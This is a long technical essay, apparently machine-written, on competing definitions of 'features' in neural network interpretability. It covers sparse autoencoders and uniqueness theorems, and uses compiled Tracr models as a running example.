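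Elhage and colleagues object that a model may use a property nobody understands yet. If AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies on an unknown chemical structure, that structure should count as a feature. The broadest alternative, counting any function of the input as a feature, includes too much. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, and in the compiled model `is_x + 3*indices` would count as a feature even though no layer computes it.

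The definition they preferred lies between these. A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron:

```
p is a feature  if  there is a size N such that networks
                    larger than N reliably have a neuron for p
```

The network size N needed for a property to get its own neuron can be different for every property. Elhage and colleagues expect any given feature to get its own neuron in a large enough network, as long as some features matter more than others. They also think that networks of any size may keep a large share of their features in superposition. So no single network has to be large enough to give every feature its own neuron.

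They concede that the definition is slightly circular. The only test of whether a network is "sufficiently large" is whether the neuron has appeared, so if a network lacks a neuron for some property, one can always say the network was too small. The definition works best for properties that already have neurons, such as the curves that vision models above a certain size detect. It helps little with properties that researchers have seen only in superposition, which are the usual case.

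The definition is also circular when used to compare models, because a researcher must already be able to recognise the same feature in different networks to check that they reliably have a neuron for it. It also makes whether a compiled variable counts as a feature depend on other networks. The trained sorter that Weiss and colleagues examined apparently counted tokens without working out each token's place. If large networks generally sort that way, `target_pos` is not a feature, even though the compiled model has six labelled dimensions for it.

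### Directions and latents

Elhage and colleagues also proposed that networks represent features as directions. In a linear representation, the activation h is a sum in which each feature contributes its own direction W_i, scaled by its value x_i:

```
h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + …
```

Only this last step is linear, and the values x_i can depend on the input in complicated ways. The formula separates a feature from its direction, but many researchers now call the direction itself the feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) found in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that "feature" is used for neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a part of a network that accounts for some behavior).

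The term "direction" is also ambiguous. In the formula above, W_i is the direction the model writes. Joshi and colleagues describe another common usage, in which a direction v is used for reading and represents a property if the dot product of v and h varies systematically with that property. The literature uses "linear representation" in at least three senses, according to *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the hypothesis.

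After the first MLP layer, the residual stream at a position holding an "x" contains the `tokens:x` axis plus the `is_x` axis. The weights give a reason to count these as two directions, since one layer wrote `is_x` separately and a later layer reads it alone. If we look only at the activations, a single direction is enough, because the two axes always appear together and can be replaced by their sum. The reading definition gives no sensible count, because the dot product with either axis, or with any positively weighted mixture of the two, rises when the token is "x".

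The sorting example shows why the difference between reading and writing matters. The one-hot code uses six written directions, but a single direction with weights 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 reads out the place as a number, because only the dimension for the current place is active. A linear readout of that number cannot recover the one-hot code. For example, even with an added constant, it cannot give 1 when the number is 3 and 0 for every other number from 0 to 5.

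A direction can also carry more than one variable. Elhage and colleagues give a scheme for packing two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and less than 1, into a single number t:

```
t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z
```

The brackets mean rounding down, and Z is a whole number that sets how precisely t stores x. With Z = 10, x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, t is 0.74. The first decimal digit gives x rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the remaining 0.04, multiplied by 10, gives y exactly. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this often. The code is probably hard to learn, takes many neurons to pack and unpack, and is useless for most computation until a layer has unpacked it. But it shows that the number of directions can differ from the number of variables.

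Whether a representation is linear also depends on which features one looks for. Neel Nanda gives an example in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. A transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello plays both sides, and represents squares along linear directions as "my colour" or "opponent's colour". Editing the activations along these directions made the model play moves that were legal on the edited board. Researchers had earlier tested whether the activations encoded each square as black, white or empty. A small nonlinear network could recover these states but a linear readout could not, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, suggested that the model might be using different features, and Nanda found that it was.

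The first search failed because a square's colour is the product of two variables, and a product is not a linear function of its factors. Let c be +1 for a square of the mover's colour and −1 for an opponent's, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The square is black when ct is +1. Activations that represent "mine" linearly can therefore look nonlinear to someone searching for "black". A defender of the linear hypothesis could explain away any failed search by proposing another set of features, but here Olah made the prediction before Nanda had the result.

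SAEs automatically produce a list of learned dictionary elements, rather than searching for a chosen property. According to Joshi and colleagues, most current work calls these elements features. Strictly, a latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and its decoder direction is a candidate vehicle in the model. Treating the latent as the feature gives an exact count, but the count partly reflects how the autoencoder was trained. For example, the penalty on activations favours one latent for `is_x` and `tokens:x` together, and six latents for the one-hot code.

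The single number is less clear-cut. One latent can rebuild it, with an average activation of 2.5 if the six places are equally common. But the decoder also has a constant offset, and if training sets that offset to 2.5, two latents pointing in opposite directions can rebuild the number with an average total activation of 1.5. The penalty is then lower with two latents, even though the program treats the number as one variable.

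Researchers also want to know whether an SAE has missed a feature or found a false one, but neither is possible if a feature is defined as a latent. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of SAE training more modestly, as a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well. Uniqueness theorems address the separate question of whether it is the only such set.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a model's representation, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Experiments are then needed to determine whether a subspace means anything. This defines a vehicle precisely, but it allows infinitely many features in both test cases, so it can't be used to count them.

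### Variables of the algorithm

Another definition selects vehicles by their role in the computation. If a trained network is like a compiled program, its features are the variables that the program manipulates, or its computational primitives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, similarly defines features as fundamental units of representation that cannot be disentangled into simpler, distinct factors. By this standard, `tokens` and `is_x` are two variables, since the program computes one from the other, and `target_pos` is one variable in either code.

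*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* defines a feature more loosely, as representing a unit of data that is useful for future computations. This definition allows for features of the input (`tokens:x` in the running example), the internal processing (`is_x`) and the output (`frac_prevs`). After the first MLP layer, it gives a different count from the strict definition because nothing later uses `tokens:x`. The survey warns that people often explain features in terms of the input when the features are part of a hidden computation or the output.

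The variables depend on the level of description even in a compiled model, which should be the ideal case for this definition because somebody wrote the program. The source program computes `target_pos` in one instruction, while the compiled weights first produce a single number and then convert it to a one-hot code. The conversion is needed because Lindner and colleagues built Tracr's attention layers to accept only categorical inputs. The six dimensions therefore reflect the compiler's design as much as the sorting algorithm.

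Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for one correct decomposition of a neural network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues see no reason why networks should have a single privileged set of parts. They consider a decomposition good if it helps researchers understand, predict and change the network, and different purposes may call for different decompositions. That seems right for the two descriptions of `target_pos`, which are both true of the same weights. But some decompositions are still better than others, because only some predict the effects of a change.

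Features also don't have to be primitives to be useful. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, so its algorithm has two variables with three values each. An SAE with enough latents may learn nine latents, one for each combination of a colour and a shape. These don't match the algorithm's variables, but they correctly divide the inputs into cases. Software testers divide inputs in the same way, and if the model treats every input within a case alike, nine tests cover its behaviour. At the extreme, each latent could stand for a single training example.

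A list of cases doesn't help predict how a model will represent new inputs. If red triangles were missing from the data, a researcher who knew the two variables, color and shape, could predict how the model would represent one, but a researcher who had only a list of the eight remaining combinations could not. This is a serious weakness when comparing a compiled model with a trained one, because the two may agree on every listed case and still differ on other inputs.

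### Prediction and causal effect

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to join vehicle and content explicitly. It defines a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in a model's activation space. The structure's activation must both predict the presence or expression of the concept and be causally relevant to it. A concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable in different contexts. The paper deliberately leaves the structure's form open, so it may be a direction, a curved surface or something else.

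The two conditions correspond to different kinds of evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its lowest rung is observing that two things occur together, the second is observing what happens after a deliberate change, and the third is asking what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. They also describe two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, to show that what a researcher can discover depends on the interactions available. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

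After the first MLP layer, `is_x` and `tokens:x` both predict perfectly whether the token is "x", but the second attention layer takes its values only from `is_x`. Changing `is_x` at that point changes the fraction the model outputs, while changing `tokens:x` has no effect. Before the first MLP layer, the `is_x` dimension is still empty, and `tokens:x` both predicts the letter and determines everything that follows. The concept therefore has exactly one feature at each of the two points, but in a different dimension.

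This answer is better than the ones the other definitions give, since it matches how the model uses the information. But the definition requires naming a layer every time and intervening on every candidate, and the result can depend on the intervention. For example, setting `is_x` to 50 would put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, so its output might reveal little about its normal computation.

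The sorting example is less settled because the count depends on which concepts the researcher chooses. If the concept is "the place where this number belongs", both codes contain one feature. If it is "belongs third", the one-hot code has a dimension for it, and a point on the number line could qualify in the other code because the definition allows any geometric form. Barez and colleagues are also inconsistent about which concepts count. They say that a concept need not have a natural human description, but they introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. Their formal definition doesn't restrict concepts to human-interpretable ones, and a comparison of models is better without that restriction.

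They add that finding one structure doesn't exclude others. A language model may refuse requests when a researcher strengthens a particular direction, and still represent refusal elsewhere and in other forms. Calling any one of these representations "the refusal feature" would then be misleading.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The definitions so far leave open how much of a model consists of features. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that research on SAEs often assumes more than the evidence supports. He accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but the strong form of the claim is that they represent essentially everything this way. A separate assumption, which he calls monosemanticity, is that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together, these two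 assumptions imply that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model.

Smith agrees that the two assumptions are logically independent. A model's units might all be understandable but encoded nonlinearly, or they might all be directions, some of which mean nothing to people. His objections therefore concern different parts of the hypothesis.

The first problem is deciding which concepts are simple. For example, "greyhound" could be a simple concept of its own or a special case of "dog". If the world has no natural list of simple concepts, there is no reason to expect a network's directions to match one. Adding latents doesn't solve this, since a large enough dictionary can have a latent for every example. The six places in the sorted list raise the same problem on a small scale.

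He also doubts that a unit has a fixed meaning apart from its use. A program's loop counter has a clear role, but it may correspond to nothing in the input or output, so someone who looked only at the texts that activate it could find it meaningless. In small language models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, but whose strongest activations across all text suggested something more specific. Researchers who label latents from their strongest examples would miss this role.

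His deepest objection, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that models may know things without representing them explicitly. A chess player may have an inner picture of the board, but can't consult another inner picture for every rule about how to use it, because the consulting would never end. At some point the system has to act in accordance with a rule without consulting a representation of it. A network might play legal knight moves because many small mechanisms work together, without any direction that represents the rule.

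The compiled `frac_prevs` model contains a simple example, `prevs`, the rule that each position should attend to itself and everything before it. The model implements this rule only as an attention pattern, so even a complete catalogue of the residual stream's features would omit it.

The objection doesn't show that SAEs are useless, and Smith, who works on them, doesn't claim that it does. Comparing a compiled model with a trained one requires only the weaker claim that some variables have vehicles we can find. But the objection does limit what a failed search can show, because a trained model may follow the same rule as the program without having a feature for it.

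### Features with more than one dimension

A different challenge accepts that features exist but denies that each is a single direction. Some quantities naturally form a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, a model can place day k at the point

```
(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))
```

Moving forward by two days is then a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, so Saturday plus two days gives Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Neither coordinate is a useful variable alone, because different days can share a value, as Tuesday and Sunday do for the cosine.

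Engels and colleagues found such circles in language models for days of the week and months of the year. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the models use these circles in some calendar arithmetic tasks. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks. This is stronger evidence than a plot in which the days lie on a circle.

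This doesn't require giving up the idea that activations are sums of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the more general form as

```
h = S_1 f_1 + S_2 f_2 + S_3 f_3 + …
```

Here f_i is a vector with as many entries as feature i has dimensions, and the columns of the matrix S_i span the feature's subspace. If f_i is a single number, S_i has one column and the formula reduces to that of Elhage and colleagues. For the weekdays, f_i is the pair of coordinates above.

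But if a feature can have any number of dimensions, the whole activation vector could count as a single feature. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes, Engels and colleagues therefore had to find a way to tell whether a multi-dimensional feature is atomic. They exclude reducible features. A feature is reducible if, roughly, one can rotate the axes so that it separates into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together.

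The circle passes the test because, however one rotates the axes, its two coordinates are usually both non-zero and are not independent, since knowing one restricts the other to at most two values. The six-dimensional one-hot code fails because only one of its dimensions is active at a time, so it splits into six one-dimensional features. `is_x` and `tokens:x` take up a plane in the compiled model, but their values all fall on one line within it, which leaves a single one-dimensional feature. The test considers only how activations are distributed, so it does not distinguish the roles of `is_x` and `tokens:x`. It also counts the circle as one feature and the one-hot code as six, although both represent a place in the list, which is a single variable in the program.

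An SAE handles circles poorly because it builds everything from single directions. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered an arc, and adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. Counting latents would therefore count one two-dimensional feature as dozens of features.

This could also hide other features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β) when it gets n latents. If β is smaller than α, the SAE gains more by covering common features ever more finely than by finding rare ones. The number of features it finds, D, then grows more slowly than the number of latents, N:

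```
D is proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α))
```

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so multiplying the number of latents by ten multiplies the number of features found by only about 6.3. In one simulation where only the most common feature was multi-dimensional, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens with real models. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss stopped improving early and the SAEs did not cover the shape with ever more latents. The shapes inside trained networks may be more like these. In either case, the number of latents would not be a count of the model's variables.

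### A definition for two models

To compare models, a researcher needs a content that doesn't refer to either model's coordinates. A program variable provides one. For any input and position, `is_x` has a definite value v, whether or not a given network computes it. The researcher can then ask whether each model has a vehicle for v. If h_A and h_B are the activations at a chosen place in models A and B, there should be readouts r_A and r_B such that

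```
r_A(h_A) = v = r_B(h_B)     on all the inputs in question
```

The readouts can differ between models, so the models don't need the same number of dimensions or the same code. But the definition has to say which readouts it permits, because a sufficiently powerful one could compute the sorted places from the original numbers, making `target_pos` seem present in a model that never computed it. If only linear readouts are allowed, the result depends on how the variable is stated. A linear readout can recover the place as a number from either a one-hot or a numerical code, but it can recover "belongs third" only from the one-hot code. A researcher therefore has to fix the variable and how finely to divide it before looking at the second model, or the choice may determine the result.

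The set of inputs matters for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them from that data alone. Two variables can also agree on every training input but differ on others. This probably happened when Vergara-Browne and Soto trained GPT-2-large to carry a program's variables and then tested it on longer strings.

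If a feature only had to be readable, `tokens:x` would count as one after the first MLP layer, where it is still recorded accurately but nothing uses it. The definition should therefore also require that, when a researcher changes the activation so that the readout gives a different value, the rest of the model responds as the program would to that value. This condition excludes `tokens:x` there but includes `is_x`. It would also include `target_pos` in either code if the later layer uses it to put each number in its place.

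## When a model's features are uniquely determined

A compiled model's program lists the variables to look for, while for a trained model the list is usually the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Comparing the two lists makes sense only if the trained model's activations uniquely determine the SAE's dictionary. If two different dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, a program variable might match a latent in one and nothing in the other.

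### The uniqueness theorem

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions only one efficient dictionary exists. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

```
f(x) = A z(x) = z_1(x) a_1 + z_2(x) a_2 + … + z_M(x) a_M
```

Here f(x) is the vector of d numbers that the model computes for input x. The columns of A are M directions of length 1, and z(x) lists each feature's strength, which cannot be negative. M can be much larger than d, but at most K features are active on any one input. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms. The equation must hold exactly for every possible input.

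When there are more directions than dimensions, different mixtures can add up to the same vector. Sparsity prevents this only if the directions are far enough apart, a requirement known as the lower restricted isometry property:

```
‖A v‖ ≥ γ ‖v‖     for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries
```

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. The condition stops small groups of directions from cancelling out. It covers 2K directions because two lists with K nonzero strengths each can differ in up to 2K places. If two such lists gave the same vector, their difference would give zero, which the condition rules out unless the lists are identical. So A and f(x) together determine z(x).

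The triangle of three arrows in a plane meets the condition when K = 1. The sum of two arrows has length 1 and the strengths (1, 1) have length √2, so the ratio is about 0.71, the lowest possible for any two arrows. When K = 2, the condition covers all three arrows, and it fails because the arrows sum to zero.

This still takes A as given. To show that A is unique, Peng and colleagues also assume that the inputs are varied enough, a condition they call richness. For every set of K features, the combinations of strengths that occur when only those features are active must not all fit into a finite number of subspaces with fewer than K dimensions. If K is 2, for example, every pair of features has to occur together, and the ratio between their strengths has to take infinitely many values.

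Under these conditions, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K active directions per input. The atomic dictionary is the only exact dictionary with M directions and K active per input, apart from the order of its columns. An exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some input. The dictionaries compared with the atomic dictionary must also satisfy the isometry condition.

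The proof compares the atoms with another dictionary B that also describes every activation exactly. Across all the inputs that use only a given set of K atoms, B may use different groups of directions, but it has only finitely many groups. By richness, one of these groups must therefore be able to produce every mixture of the K atoms. If B also has at most K directions active at a time, this group spans the same subspace as the K atoms.

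With K = 2, atoms 1 and 2 span one plane, atoms 1 and 3 span another, and the planes meet in a line along atom 1. B has the same planes, so one of its directions must lie along that line. That direction points the same way as atom 1, because strengths can't be negative.

Peng and colleagues rule out smaller dictionaries by linking each atom to the directions in B that rebuild it. They show that if B uses fewer than 2K directions at a time, they can pair every atom with one of its linked directions without using any direction twice. B therefore has at least M directions. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and provide versions checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

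They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would then have been better.

### A smaller dictionary than the program's own

Richness fails for any compiled Tracr program with more than one dimension active at a time, because a finite number of inputs produces a finite number of activations, and these fit on finitely many lines through the origin. In `frac_prevs`, for example, up to five dimensions are active at once after the second attention layer: a letter, an index, `one`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each of the four letters can occur with one value of the fraction at the first position, two at the second, and so on up to five at the fifth. The positions that hold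 letters therefore have only 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 60 possible activations, which fit on 60 lines through the origin.

Richness is an idealisation even for the largest language models. They also have a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so strictly speaking they don't satisfy it. This matters less in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^4,700 texts of 1,000 tokens. The requirement that every set of K features occur together is a bigger problem. If a model has one feature for "this token is *the*" and another for "this token is *cat*", no input can activate both at the same position.

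Its failure has consequences for `frac_prevs`. The dimension `one` always holds 1, and exactly one index dimension is active at each position that holds a letter. We can therefore merge `one` into each of the five index directions. For the second position, the merged direction is

```
g_1 = (indices:1 + one) / √2
indices:1 + one = √2 · g_1
```

In the input x, a, c, x, the program's own dictionary needs four active directions to describe the "a" (`tokens:a`, `indices:1`, `one` and `frac_prevs`), while the merged dictionary needs three. At the opening marker, `tokens:bos` can absorb `one` in the same way if no index dimension is active there. The merged dictionary has 13 directions instead of 14, with at most four active instead of five, and reproduces every activation exactly.

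The merged dictionary also satisfies the isometry condition. Any two merged directions have a dot product of 1/2, which gives γ ≈ 0.71. The program's variables are therefore not atoms in the theorem's sense, because no such dictionary could exist if they were.

`is_x` and `tokens:x` can also share a direction, because they are always active together at this point. That leaves 12 directions, with at most three active at once. Each of the 60 activations could even have its own direction, so that only one is active at a time, but some of those directions almost coincide, and γ falls to about 0.06. Requiring a larger γ would rule out this 60-direction dictionary, but it wouldn't restore the program's own dictionary.

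A sparse autoencoder could avoid the problem with `one`, because its decoder has a constant offset that can hold the 1 without using a latent. But a different ambiguity remains. Before the first MLP layer, once we set `one` aside, each activation is a letter direction plus an index direction. For any vector w,

```
letter + index = (letter + w) + (index − w)
```

We can add any vector w to all four letter directions and subtract it from all five index directions without changing any activation. This gives infinitely many dictionaries with the same number of directions and the same number active. If an "a" could occur at twice its usual strength while the index stayed at 1, the added and subtracted w's would no longer cancel. This is why richness requires strengths to vary as well as combinations. The merged latents for colour and shape in the previous section also depend on strengths not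 varying. A single "blue square" direction describes blue and square exactly if they always occur at full strength, but not if their strengths vary independently.

The difference between `one` and the index dimensions can be found in the compiled model's weights, but not in its activations alone. Lindner and colleagues included `one` partly so that MLP layers could add a constant to their sums, and those layers read it separately.

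### Weaker conditions, and a separate problem with activations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. This is a weaker requirement than finding the model's true features, which they don't try to show because nobody has a list of those features to check against. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are right, but if the runs disagree, at least one must be wrong.

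They also apply the isometry condition only to combinations of directions that the data use, so it can be checked on a trained SAE. Instead of Peng and colleagues' richness, they assume that, for any given feature, two random inputs sometimes share that feature and no other. A finite set of inputs can satisfy this assumption. `frac_prevs` does not satisfy it because all inputs share `one`. Without `one`, the activations before the first MLP layer would satisfy it, since an "a" at the first position and an "a" at the second share only the letter. But the letter and index directions could still shift by w, so varied combinations are not enough to determine the features uniquely without some condition on strengths.

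Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary need not give stable activations. Suppose a dictionary in the plane contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The vector (2, 1) is then

```
2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1)
1 · (1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2
```

Both descriptions use two directions. Two SAEs could learn this dictionary and still differ in which latents are active. A comparison based only on directions would not detect this difference.

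Barez and colleagues think such overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models, because so many features are correlated. They describe changing the model instead. Researchers have trained a language model further, together with its SAE, while pushing the SAE's directions towards right angles. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but they are the altered model's features, which matters if the aim was to compare the original with a compiled model.

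### Training the same autoencoder twice

The theorems concern dictionaries that describe activations exactly or minimise some loss, and training may not find either kind. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and only 42% of these had a close counterpart in the other SAE. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

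Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in no other run. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss features that an SAE trained with another seed would have learned.

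Paulo and Belrose attribute the result to the loss function, which has many local minima. If they are right, different runs could stop at different imperfect approximations of the same atoms, so the result is not direct evidence against a unique set of features. It does show that a single SAE can't be trusted to have found the atoms.

Other results support the idea that SAE training is part of the problem. Ordinary training doesn't tie a latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of the two to equal 1 for every latent. This made SAEs with about 65,000 latents on the language model Gemma 2 2B more consistent across seeds, although the model and its activations were unchanged.

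The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the same Gemma model, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents would appear again. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two dictionaries converge as data increase, but they have to assume that all the best solutions share one set of features, which more data can't guarantee.

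SAEs can also appear stable because of how they were set up. Brzozowski and Chung report that archetypal SAEs, which were designed to be stable, owed their good results to a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose similarly warn that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, all started from the same seed, which may have helped researchers match latents across layers.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

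A canonical set of features would be unique, complete, and made of parts that don't divide further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents between SAEs of different sizes to test whether SAEs find such a set. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. These tended to have no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, and so carried information that it lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Other latents made reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented.

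To test whether latents divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The parts resembled latents in SAEs about the same size as the second.

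This is good evidence that the larger SAE's directions share components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those components. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

Peng and colleagues try to reconcile these findings with the existence of atoms. Their recovery principle concerns dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms, which is presumably the usual case. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common. For a dictionary of m latents, the tail is

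```
T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M
```

If the dictionary's loss is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, it approximately recovers every atom for which

```
p_i ≥ C · T(m)
```

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, the tail shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer. A local minimum is acceptable as long as its loss is low enough.

If p_i is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of m, so 32 times as many latents would guarantee about 5.7 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the experimenter has chosen the right K and that, for any two atoms, each is sometimes active without the other. The variables of `frac_prevs` don't meet this last requirement because `one` is always active.

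Peng and colleagues relax that requirement for some hierarchies, in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is. In these cases a large enough dictionary still recovers which inputs activate each feature, but not necessarily the directions. If z_p and z_c are the strengths of parent and child, and a_p and a_c their directions, then for any λ ≥ 0

```
z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λ z_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λ a_p)
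```

The same thing can happen to program variables. The fraction in `frac_prevs` is positive whenever `is_x` is 1, so `frac_prevs` can be the parent. On the input x, a, c, x, `frac_prevs` has the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. With λ = 1/2, an equally exact dictionary would have a latent with the values 3/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1, along the same direction and active at the same positions. A researcher who checked only where the latent was active would conclude that it was `frac_prevs`, although its values no longer equal the fraction.

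### Three tests of the recovery principle

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model.

The researchers expected common features in small SAEs to persist in all larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the Nvidia model had a counterpart in all five larger SAEs. When latents were matched by the similarity of their activations instead of their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. The results also depend on the sparsity setting. When the researchers let the 4,096-latent SAE for the Google model use 128 latents per text instead of 32, the share of persistent directions fell to 58.7%.

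The theory also implies that the more common features should be the persistent ones. This was clearly true in the SAEs with 16,384 or more latents, and less clearly true in the smallest. This prediction is a more specific test of the theory than persistence alone, which other theories could explain.

The next prediction was that SAEs trained on different data would share the features common in both datasets. Across pairs of SAEs trained on five collections of text, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For the directions that principal component analysis found, the median match rate was 1% and the highest was 15%. But the collections overlapped, and according to the list of their contents, only two of the ten pairs had no dataset in common. One pair was texts with and without Wikipedia material, and the other was two random halves. Shared data may have raised the highest SAE match rates.

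Finally, large SAEs should recover broad and narrow features together. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that picked out the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. On average, SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered every level of these hierarchies best. With 512 latents, a latent for words starting with "a" was active on 88% of the words starting with "ap". This fell to 34% with 2,048 latents and rose to 93% with 131,072.

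In Peng and colleagues' account, an SAE that has too few latents, or may use too few at once, saves space by merging atoms that often occur together. Raising the number of active latents in the smaller SAEs removed the dip for words starting with "a", as expected if the limit caused it. The same merging could explain the composite latents that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2. The SAEs they studied used only about 35 to 44 latents per token, which may have been too few. But nobody has shown that these composites disappear with a higher limit, and Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream of any language model.

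### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared in another run. The average was about 75%, but latents varied widely. Roughly 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

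The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones and had less effect. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Their descriptions mostly concerned surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. More training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

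The unstable latents had different individual directions from run to run but occupied much the same subspace. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that training with different seeds produces different axes for the same region of activation space.

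They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The isometry condition gives a reason to expect this, because any three directions in a plane can be weighted so that they cancel out, which makes γ zero as soon as the condition covers three of them.

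The result for GPT-2 is less clear-cut than the artificial one. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents filled about 60% of GPT-2's activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so they were far from confined to a single plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports this mechanism but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. This is a better control than principal component analysis for the claim that stability reflects something the model has learned, because the trained and random models had the same architecture and SAE settings.

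### How far the results conflict

The reported figures range from 30% of latents shared to more than 90%, but much of the disagreement disappears when we order the results for different seeds by dictionary size.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Matched in another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Google text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
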